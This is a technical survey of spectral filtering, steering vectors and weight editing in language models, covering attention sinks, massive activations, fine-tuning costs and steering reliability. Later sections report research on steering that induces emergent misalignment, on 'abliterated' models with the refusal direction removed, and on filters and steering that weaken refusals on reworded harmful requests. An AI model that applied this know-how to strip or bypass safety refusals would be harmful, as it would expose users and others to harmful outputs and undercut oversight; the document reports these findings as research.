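Some frequencies carry the content of an answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8, and only later converts 14 into February. Around layer 18, the last token's hidden state represents the sum n through pairs of features that behave like

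sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The waves here run along the number line, not along the text or the layers. Each period works like a clock hand that completes one turn every T numbers. On the hand with period 10, 14 and 24 are both at four-tenths of a turn, but they are at opposite positions on the hand with period 20.

To test whether the model uses these features, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain additions and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. For each chosen period, they read the sine and cosine values s and c, computed r = √(s² + c²), and replaced the two values with

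10r sin(2πn′/T) and 10r cos(2πn′/T)

where n′ is the new sum. Four months after March gives 7, for example, and steering to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

Averaged over all prompts, this moved probability to the intended answers, but it was much less reliable on single prompts. The edit worked well for most targets on the question about seven months after January, but largely failed on the one about three months after January. It also needed the factor of 10, which made it far stronger than the model's own signal. Feucht and colleagues conclude that these features alone do not fully override the later layers.

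For weekdays, steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, a choice they based on the results and could not explain. When they copied parts of hidden states from weekday questions into plain addition problems, Monday behaved like 5. The two numberings may be the same. Counting on from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10 and the next Monday 12, and these are equivalent to 0 and 2 at the periods they steered for weekdays (2, 5 and 10).

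Switching off neurons gives further evidence that the periodic features matter. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write to these features. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on additions and from 81% to 37% on questions about months up to a year ahead. Two of the neurons encode only whether the sum is odd or even, which is the wave with period 2. A low-pass filter along the number line would remove this wave first, because it is the fastest of the six. Switching off just those two neurons moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side.

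## When the discarded part of the spectrum was needed

A filter would remove the wave that separates odd from even sums first, even though the model needs it. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found a larger example in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. One twentieth of the directions in the hidden state have little direct effect on which word comes next, yet prediction breaks down without them.

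### Bands of the output matrix

The model computes its word scores by normalising the final hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_u, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The singular value decomposition is

W_u = U S V^T

where the columns of V are the modes and each has a singular value σ_j. If the hidden state has the coefficient c_j along a mode, that mode adds a vector of length σ_j|c_j| to the scores. A mode with a small singular value therefore has little direct effect on the choice of word. Unlike the modes of Σ_H, these come from the model's weights alone and need no calibration pairs.

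Each hidden state in LLaMA 2 13B has 5,120 numbers. Cancedda sorted the model's 5,120 modes from largest to smallest singular value and divided them into 20 bands of 256. The first mode mostly reflects how common each token is. Cancedda calls the last band "dark", after dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly.

The basic filter is a hard projection that keeps the first k bands and deletes the rest. A milder version deletes only the components that are dark for both the unembedding matrix and the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's initial vector. The control deletes the same number of random directions. If the dark band were noise, deleting it should hardly change the loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. Cancedda measured the loss on 405 English web texts containing 13,268 tokens.

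In one experiment, Cancedda filtered the output of a single feed-forward block at a time. In the 13B model, the blocks in layers 0 and 3 (counting from zero) mattered far more than the others. For layer 3, the loss stayed high even when the filter kept 95% of the modes, and fell only when it kept the last band too. Filtering the whole residual stream after layer 3 also raised the loss considerably. Up to about layers 20 to 25, even the milder filter did more harm than deleting random directions.

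### Where unneeded attention goes

This happens because an attention head's weights over the available tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many heads put the unneeded weight on the first token, a special marker for the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023.

Suppose an attention head gives the first token an attention score of 5 and three other tokens a score of 0. The weights are proportional to e⁵, 1, 1 and 1, so the first token gets 98% of the attention and the other three share 2%. If a filter lowers the first score to 0, the other three tokens together get 75%, and the head copies much more information from them. The filter has then changed the output a lot, even though it altered only modes that have little effect on the word scores.

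In LLaMA 2 13B, the feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a very large vector, almost entirely in the dark band, to the first token's hidden state. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers remove it. The first token serves as an attention sink, and a dark direction suits this role because whatever a head copies from the sink should affect the next-word prediction as little as possible.

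Two further tests support this explanation. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the loss still fell sharply once the filter kept the last band. In the second test, Cancedda swapped the part of each token that the filter would have deleted with the same part of a token at the same position in another text. The start marker is identical in every text, so the swap left it unchanged, and this time the last band made no sharp difference. This shows that the particular content of the band matters little outside the first token. It doesn't show that the band could be removed from those other tokens without harm, because the swap kept a typical amount of dark signal in every token.

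### Keeping the tail

Cancedda then built filters that keep the dark band and delete the bands just before it. Deleting a quarter of the modes after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda presents this as a small increase, but it raises perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 31%, from about 11.8 to 15.5. The deleted bands therefore contain information the model uses, though they are less critical than the dark band.

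The difference shows in generated text. Cancedda gave the 13B model a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska and applied filters with a 10% cutoff after layer 3. With the milder filter, the model produced a string of letters and numbers. With random directions deleted, it repeated a question about the most beautiful thing in the world. With the tail-keeping filter, it wrote a coherent paragraph about the size of grizzly bears.

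The results were similar on 117 samples of program code and in the 7B and 70B models, although the 70B model builds its sink vector in two steps, in layers 2 and 8. Cancedda also noticed that a few later tokens attract attention from many others. From about layer 13, these tokens had an unusually large dark component, but their hidden states pointed in a different direction from the first token's. Cancedda could not tell whether they were also sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) has since shown that some models have sinks fundamentally different from the first-token kind, but their effect on generated text is still unknown.

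### Why the first token becomes a sink

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. When a head averages n independent vectors with equal weights, it divides their variance by n. The first token's attention output isn't averaged this way, so it varies more than that of later tokens.

In LLaMA-2-7B, this unusual output activates a few feed-forward neurons with very large weights, which write to a few entries of the hidden state. After the next normalisation, the largest entry was 263 times the average size. To test the explanation, Li and colleagues stopped the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. Multiplying its deviation from the mean by a large factor also made it a sink, but multiplying the whole vector by that factor did not.

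Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger them when placed first in the text. Normalisation then turns the hidden states of the affected tokens into nearly the same vector, whatever the tokens were. This gives attention heads a fixed target that they can learn to use in every text.

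The two phenomena usually occur together, but they can be separated. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widely the heads use sinks.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
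| a bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| attention gates that depend on the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models kept their attention sinks, but with much smaller activations. The gates nearly eliminated both the sinks and the large activations, presumably because a head that can switch itself off has no surplus attention to place. Perplexity hardly changed in any version, so a mode that LLaMA 2 needs may be unnecessary in a model with gates. A list of modes that are safe to suppress in one architecture therefore does not carry over to another.

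### One token with most of the variance

Massive activations also distort the covariance matrices from which most spectral filters get their modes. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for hidden states without the mean subtracted. Stack the hidden states of a text as the rows of a matrix X. Its largest squared singular value, σ_1², is the greatest sum of squared coefficients along any one direction. The direction of the first token is one candidate, so

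σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α is the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. In the models they measured, the first token's length grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If it is 1,000 and 999 other tokens have length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total.

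In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token kept the length of that token's hidden state within a factor of two of the other tokens'. The share of attention heads with a sink at the first token fell from between 85% and 100% to zero.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that measurements based on variance can be misleading when a single direction dominates. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of them. In the middle layers of ten models, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. A dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading direction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that mattered most for prediction did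 not reappear when Delisle and Tan repeated the training from a different random start.

The variance of such a mode depends on which tokens are used to estimate it. Suppose that in texts of 100 tokens, the first token always has a coefficient of 1,000 along some mode and the others have 0. The variance is 9,900 over all tokens, but 0 over the first tokens alone or the remaining tokens alone. Judged by variance, the same mode can therefore appear to be the most important in the model or to have no effect.

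Leaving out the first position does not always solve the problem. It reduced the leading direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Sun and colleagues report that full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations. For a published set of Qwen dictionaries, a cutoff based on the length of the hidden states worked better. Delisle and Tan excluded hidden states more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length, and each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of them. Before the exclusion, the error outside the leading direction, as a share of the variance there, was 92 to 220 times the overall figure. Afterwards, it was about 1.03 times the overall figure.

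Filters calibrated on captions could have the same problem. Averaging over a caption's tokens leaves out the start marker but may include a full stop with a massive activation. If that token has a coefficient of 1,000 along some mode, it adds 20 to the average for a 50-token caption and 25 for a 40-token one. The difference in length alone then contributes 5 to d, which could exceed any real difference between truthful and invented content. SRF damps the modes with the largest variance in d most strongly, so it would suppress this mode as if it represented hallucination.

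Merging the filter into later layers gives some protection, because in LLaMA 2 7B the massive activations enter the stream in the second of 32 layers, and SRF edits only what layers 16 to 32 add. But the block that removes them is in layer 31, which SRF does edit, so a gain of 0.1 on that mode would leave nine-tenths of the massive activation in place. SRF's results on captions suggest that this is not happening on a large scale. Comparing the leading modes of Σ_H with the direction of the first token's hidden state would show whether it is happening.

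### Small variance, large effect

Outside the massive activations, directions with very little variance can still be essential. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its directions of highest variance and measured perplexity on 16 held-out samples.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
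| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Removing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Massive activations probably explain much of this, since Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2. Most of what distinguishes ordinary words from one another must then lie in the remaining 3%. The result would be less striking if Salfati had excluded the first token before computing the shares of variance.

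Variance can be a poor measure of a feature's importance even without massive activations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to detect both a simple and a complex feature of the same inputs. It learned both perfectly, and both had the same role in its output layer, but the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the complex one for about 5%. Training the network on the complex feature first narrowed the gap, so a feature's variance depends partly on when the network learned it.

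### Testing a filter on ordinary text

A mode with low variance or a weak direct effect on the word scores is therefore not necessarily noise, and one with high variance is not necessarily harmful. The only way to find out is to change the mode and observe what the model does.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) shows that even a mild spectral edit can affect sinks. Yang and Song took the hidden states of a whole prompt at one layer, subtracted the mean, multiplied up to 32 leading modes by different gains, and rescaled the result to its original total size. They chose the gains by comparing prompts that were close to forming a sink with prompts that were not. The edit weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. Random changes of the same size did not have comparable effects, so a filter designed for another purpose would probably disturb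 sinks only if it overlapped with these patterns. Because the direction of the effect differed between models, a test on one model does not predict the effect in another.

Weakening a sink is not always harmful. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some of the entries that sustain the massive activation before they reached the attention blocks of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. The paper recommends weakening sinks without eliminating them. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a model can tolerate a filter gain below 1 on a mode whose complete removal would be damaging, which favours soft filters over hard ones.

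Cancedda's experiments can be adapted to test other filters. A researcher would measure the filtered model's loss on ordinary text unrelated to the target behaviour, then repeat the test with the same number of random modes and the same gains. Filtering only the first token, and then only the others, would show whether damage comes from the sink. If it does, the filter can skip the affected tokens, or it can set aside the dominant direction, edit the rest and add the direction back. Delisle and Tan did the latter for their dictionaries, which reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

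The test should also include long passages of generated text, because LLaMA 2 often repeated itself when Cancedda's filters disrupted the sinks.

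## Filtering compared with fine-tuning: cost and side effects

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. For each batch, the computer runs the model forward, measures the error, works backward through the layers to find how each weight affects that error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A spectral filter needs no backward pass and uses much less memory. It saves less computation than one might expect from papers on steering, which often introduce the method as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, and experiments do not show that steering has fewer side effects.

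### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The common cheaper version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8, then B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adding BA to W after training lets the model run at its original speed.

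Like an adapter, a merged filter adds a matrix to W, since FW = W + (F − I)W. When Nullu deletes four directions, the added matrix has rank 4, so the edit is no larger than a small adapter. But the filter can only rescale W's existing output along the filter's modes, while an adapter can add output in new directions in response to any pattern in the input. This makes the adapter more powerful and its effects harder to predict.

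### Memory, access and undoing the edit

The table compares the methods for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| | Spectral filter | Low-rank adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | matched pairs | example answers | example answers |
| Gradients | none | for A and B | for every weight |
| Optimiser memory | none | about 0.16 GB | about 56 GB |
| Extra multiplications per token, merged | none | none | none |
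| Extra multiplications per token, separate | up to 4% | about 0.3% | – |

The optimiser memory comes from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which keeps two running averages for each trained weight. At four bytes per average, these take up 56 GB for 7 billion weights. Rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-7B have about 20 million weights, so their averages take up 0.16 GB. Both kinds of training also store intermediate results for the backward pass. A filter needs only the differences d, which take up about 50 MB per layer for 3,000 pairs.

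Gradient training can need almost as few resources as filtering if it trains only a steering vector. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this with full tuning of LLaMA-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers. With the steering vector, the optimiser state took 128 KB instead of 7.5 GB. Sending the updated weights to the machines that generate the answers took 22 seconds in total instead of 28 minutes. The memory figures amount to one byte per trained number. Adam would normally need about eight times as much in both cases, so the ratio of roughly 60,000 would be the same.

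All these methods require access to the weights. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* points out that steering a model as it runs also requires control over its hidden states at every step. The paper looks for text that has the same effect as steering when added to the prompt. It found a suffix that reproduced a vector for answering in German almost perfectly, but had less success with a vector for bypassing refusals.

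An operator can switch off a live filter or a separate adapter for a single request. Once either is merged into the weights, the simplest way to undo it is to restore a copy of the original weights. A hard projection has no inverse. A soft filter can in principle be reversed by dividing each mode by its gain, but at the Wiener filter's exponent of 60, many gains may be so close to zero that rounding has already destroyed the content of those modes.

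### The arithmetic of a filter

Take SRF's calibration set of about 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 captions, and suppose that each caption and its image take up 650 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about one multiplication per weight for each token, so the forward passes need

6,000 × 650 × 7 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications

Computing the outer products for 16 layers adds about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, and one eigendecomposition per layer adds roughly 10¹³ in total, so the forward passes account for more than 99.9% of the work.

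Training an adapter takes about twice as much computation per token as a forward pass, because the error has to be propagated back through every matrix. But ordinary fine-tuning would use only the 3,000 truthful captions, so one pass through them would take about as many multiplications as calibrating the filter. The filter's main advantages are that it needs less memory and doesn't require choosing a learning rate or deciding when to stop training, although its user still has to choose which layers to filter and how strongly.

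If the filter is not merged, each layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 4,096 × 4,096 entries. Over 16 layers that makes about 268 million extra multiplications per token, or 3.8% of the model's 7 billion. Many filters can avoid most of this. Since a gain of 1 changes nothing, the filter can be written as

F h = h − Σ (1 − g_j)(q_j · h) q_j

where the sum includes only the modes whose gain differs from 1. Each of these costs about 8,192 multiplications, so a filter on 16 modes in 16 layers adds 2.1 million per token, or 0.03%. With more than 2,048 modes, the full matrix is cheaper. SRF changes up to 3,000 modes, but its user could ignore those with gains very close to 1. An unmerged rank-8 adapter adds about 20 million multiplications, far fewer than the full filter. Once merged, filters and adapters cost the same, which is nothing.

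### GPT-6 Astra's edit as a filter

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) describes an edit that is neither clearly filtering nor clearly fine-tuning. Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Before the edit, the small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and 93% of its answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues take this as a sign that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them.

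Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out what Astra did. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of some productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the average hidden states, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u. This is the usual difference in means. Astra then edited the columns w_j of the feed-forward output matrix in layers 15 and 19:

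w_j′ = w_j − c (u · w_j) u

Applying this to every column gives a merged filter with a gain of 1 − c on the mode u and 1 on everything else. Setting c = 1 removes u. Astra finally chose c = 6, which gives a gain of −5, so each edited column's component along u is reversed and made five times as large. In the earlier two-number example, a column with coefficients (3, −1) would become (−15, −1). Astra tested each version on a new batch of training problems, so small differences in the table may be noise.

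| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | about 9% |
| every column, gain 0 | 33% |
| every column, gain −1 | 43% |
| every column, gain −2 | 48% |
| a random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, gain −5 | 55% |

The final edit changes only the 64 columns, out of 3,584, that wrote most strongly along u in looping text. If a_j is the activation of neuron j, which multiplies column w_j, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream at each token:

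−6 (Σ a_j (u · w_j)) u

The direction is always u, but the amount depends on which neurons are active. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore describe the edit as activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The algebra supports this description, which also fits any one-mode filter merged into weights. Astra contributed the diagnosis, the texts and the choice of columns. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much better direction than the small model's real answers, and that training a separate vector to set the strength improved the edit further.

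Astra's search took 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. Barry replaced the second step with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, that searches for the smallest set of changes that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount while hardly moving productive ones. Two runs of about a minute each produced an edit that changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests.

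The search can also fail. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 more searches with Astra on two Qwen models and seven kinds of task. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights. Three searches for the same mathematics task raised accuracy by 29.5, 27.3 and 5.0 points. The best of these changed 1,023 numbers and the worst changed about a million, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

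### When gradient training finds a steering vector

None of these searches shows whether ordinary training would have done better. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned the same small model on its own correct answers, changing only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 1,398 weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to about 43%, and changing 140 raised it to 39%. Choosing the 1,398 weights at random gave 16.3%. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough.

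Many of the chosen weights multiply neurons whose activations hardly vary. One of these neurons has a mean activation of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067, or 2.5% of the mean. Changing its output column by Δ therefore adds about −2.688Δ at every token, which is almost exactly a constant steering vector. The model has no constant offsets, so gradient descent changes these neurons' output weights to get the same effect.

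To test this explanation, Syed trained only four such columns and added the three equivalent vectors, one per layer, to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the vectors scored 45.8%, the trained edit 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%. However, slightly fewer answers ended properly with the vectors. The larger edits also contain other weights that contribute to their effect.

Which method scores higher depends on how many tokens the model may generate. In one set of runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768, the trained edit scored 45.7% and Astra's scored 52.1%. Combining Astra's edit with a larger trained edit at half strength gave 62.2%, ten points more than Astra's alone, with about half as many tokens. With Astra's edit, the model can reason at length but often fails to stop, and the trained edit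 helps it stop.

Both edits work more by removing an obstacle than by adding ability. The unedited model already scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode off. Barry notes that Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, at mathematics.

### Steering vectors as weight edits and training signals

Steer2Edit turns a steering vector into a different filter for each component of the model. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from the difference in means, v, of a block's outputs. For each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, with output weights W, the method has three steps:

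1. Require the edit to change the output only along v.
2. Make it respond to the same inputs that already make the component write along v. The matching input direction is k = W^T v / ‖W^T v‖.
3. Compute the cosine between v and the component's average output. Ignore cosines below a threshold and set the strength m in proportion to the rest, with the same sign.

The edit is then

W′ = W + m v k^T = (I + (m / ‖W^T v‖) v v^T) W

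The second form is also a merged filter, with gain 1 + m/‖W^T v‖ on the mode v. Components that usually write along v get a gain above 1, those that usually write against v get a gain below 1, and most others are unchanged.

At the same performance on ordinary tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best live steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. These main comparisons are with other steering methods, not with fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues also list extra computation while the model runs as a disadvantage of live steering, but a fixed vector could be added to a block's constant offset, if it has one, without any extra computation.

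*WAQS* (2026) achieves something similar with a classifier that scores a hidden state by a quadratic formula, h^T A h + b · h. If A is symmetric, the direction that raises this score fastest is 2Ah + b, so a step of size s gives

h′ = (I + 2sA) h + s b

This edit combines a steering vector b with a spectral filter. The filter's modes are the eigenvectors of A, and the gain on each is 1 + 2sλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The edit depends on the input, but it can be merged into the model's weights because it is linear apart from the constant b.

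One can also filter the result of fine-tuning. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a trained adapter, compute its singular value decomposition BA = U S V^T and multiply each singular value by a gain. This is the same as applying the filter U diag(g) U^T to the adapter's output. With about 1,000 gains per model, the edit improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA by up to 4.4 points. They call the method training-free, but it uses gradients to set the gains. Random gains sometimes also beat the unedited adapter, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the adapter rather than from finding its harmful components.

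Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, steer the model only while training an adapter. For each training question, they subtract the average hidden state for the model's own answer from the average for the reference answer. At a middle layer, they then either rotate the hidden states a tenth of the way toward this difference or add the difference averaged over all questions.

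At least one of the two versions improved on plain LoRA in 11 of 12 combinations of Qwen model and dataset. The exception was a programming test. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, rotation raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 64.1%, while random vectors lowered it to 54.8%. On Llama-3.2-3B, rotation gained only 0.2 points on average with the layer chosen for Qwen, although other layers worked better on GSM8K. Adding the vector again at test time removed the gain. Chen and colleagues also used steering vectors in reinforcement learning, where they recovered a useful signal from questions that otherwise give no gradient because all the sampled answers are wrong.

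### Side effects on the same model

Syed tested both edits on the same model, so their side effects are directly comparable. The trained edit here has 139,750 weights, about as many as Astra's. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No edit | Astra's edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, reasoning off | 41.0 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| GSM8K, reasoning off | 55.5 | 57.3 | 54.9 |
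| HumanEval (programming), reasoning off | 34.1 | 36.6 | 29.3 |
| HumanEval, reasoning on | 27.4 | 32.3 | 23.8 |

With reasoning off, Astra's edit lowered the score on MATH-500 from 41.0% to 37.2% but did not lower it on GSM8K, the other mathematics test. The trained edit lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 34.1% to 29.3%, a difference of eight problems out of 164. Neither drop is statistically significant, though the one on MATH-500 comes close. The edits also used different data, so the most we can conclude is that the table shows no sign that avoiding gradients made Astra's edit safer.

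Scores like these can miss damage to the text. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) measured the quality of open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, constant steering raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and the share of repeated three-word sequences from 0.01 to 0.12. A language model picked the steered answers as better only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for answers produced by prompting for the same change. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tried to switch off hidden triggers in 16 models by steering. It also warns that multiple-choice tests can overlook damage to written answers.

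### Misalignment from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can do the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their hidden states. They then added this average to the original model's hidden states and gave the model harmful requests from two safety benchmarks.

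The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, while the original model gave almost none. In eight categories, including disinformation and economic harm, the steered model gave more of these answers than the fine-tuned model did. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. Stronger steering increased misalignment up to a point, after which the text became incoherent and the measured rate of misalignment fell.

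Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than fine-tuning, but they did not compare the two at equal strength. They multiplied the steering vector by 3, so each steered layer received three times the average shift that fine-tuning had caused there. The vector also came from a fine-tuned model. The experiment shows that a single direction can carry broad misalignment, but it does not show that steering creates misalignment from harmless data.

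A filter with gains between 0 and 1 cannot add such a vector to a hidden state that lacks it, but removing a direction can also have broad effects. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction associated with refusing requests. These models comply with almost any request. A filter that reduced a mode overlapping with this direction could accidentally weaken refusals, and the standard tests for hallucination would not detect the change.

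### Specificity when the inputs change

Some models also refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used steering to reduce these mistaken refusals in four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and looked for three kinds of side effect:

- general: does the model keep its fluency and its scores on unrelated tests?
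- control: does it still refuse requests that really are harmful?
- robustness: does it still refuse them when someone alters the wording to get around its safeguards?

Of twelve earlier steering papers that they reviewed, two checked control and none checked robustness.

They compared five methods, each adjusted to preserve refusals of harmful requests. All passed the first two checks fairly well except a trained vector, which lowered one Qwen model's MMLU score by 29 points. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and method, safety fell by about one percentage point on plainly harmful requests and about 16 points on the altered requests. Safety on the altered requests fell in every combination, by between 5 and 30 points.

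One of the five methods, a hard filter, computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, makes the first perpendicular to the second, and removes the hidden states' component along the resulting direction. On plainly harmful requests, safety fell by 3 points in one model and rose in the other three. On altered requests, safety fell by 9 to 25 points. Making the two directions perpendicular therefore does not separate mistaken refusals from justified ones on inputs unlike those used to compute the directions.

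Goyal and Daumé did not fine-tune the models for the same purpose, so their results do not show whether an adapter would have been safer. They do show that a filter can pass the usual checks and still weaken a safeguard. The tests of SRF and the Wiener filter described earlier cover general abilities but not refusals, with or without altered wording.

### The best case for each method

Steering works best when the model already has an ability but something keeps it from using it. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning in four models on two datasets, and the vectors often matched the accuracy of models fully tuned by reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that a very small edit can be enough, but training the vectors required gradients. A calibrated filter has the clearest advantage when memory is too limited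 for a backward pass, or when an operator wants to vary the filter's strength between requests.

Fine-tuning has worked better when the model has to do something new or when the change must hold beyond the training examples. On AxBench, fine-tuning methods scored far higher than difference in means. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* trains two small fine-tunes, one for a behaviour and one for its opposite, and uses the difference between their weight changes as a direction. Before general abilities suffered, adding or subtracting this direction often changed flattery and misalignment in a wider range of situations than activation steering did.

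Among studies of spectral filters, the work on SEA by Qiu and colleagues comes closest to an equal test against fine-tuning, because it used the same kind of data for both. Fine-tuning did better on truthful and informative answers, while the nonlinear filter did better on social bias but reduced the model's factual knowledge.

The studies of Nullu, SRF and the Wiener filter do not compare them with an adapter trained on the same pairs. The LURE captions would suit such a test because each pair already has the preferred and rejected versions that DPO requires. One could train a rank-4 adapter on the pairs that Nullu uses to delete four directions, and adjust both edits until they leave the same number of invented objects. The test could then compare how many real objects the captions still mention and whether the model still refuses when a request is reworded.

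## How reliably steering and filtering hold

An edit that improves an average score can still fail on a particular prompt or in a new setting. The most detailed experiments on this problem test edits to a single direction, whereas a filter like SRF edits many modes.

### Agreement between calibration pairs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering vectors worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 behaviours and Llama 2-7B-Chat.

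For each behaviour, Braun took 250 two-choice questions, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model read each question twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the other answer. Subtracting the two hidden states at the answer token in layer 13 gives a difference d. The average difference, written m, is the steering vector. Braun's measure of agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and m:

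agreement = average of (d · m) / (‖d‖ ‖m‖)

Suppose two pairs give the differences 3q_1 + 4q_2 and 3q_1 − 4q_2. Each difference has length 5, and their average, 3q_1, has length 3, so the agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. If both differences were 3q_1, the agreement would be 1.

Braun then added m to the hidden states on 500 other questions and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the matching answer. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average shifts and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Both rank correlations were statistically significant across the 36 behaviours. The differences pointed in similar directions for the six behaviours that responded best, but were scattered for the six that responded worst, with some perpendicular to m.

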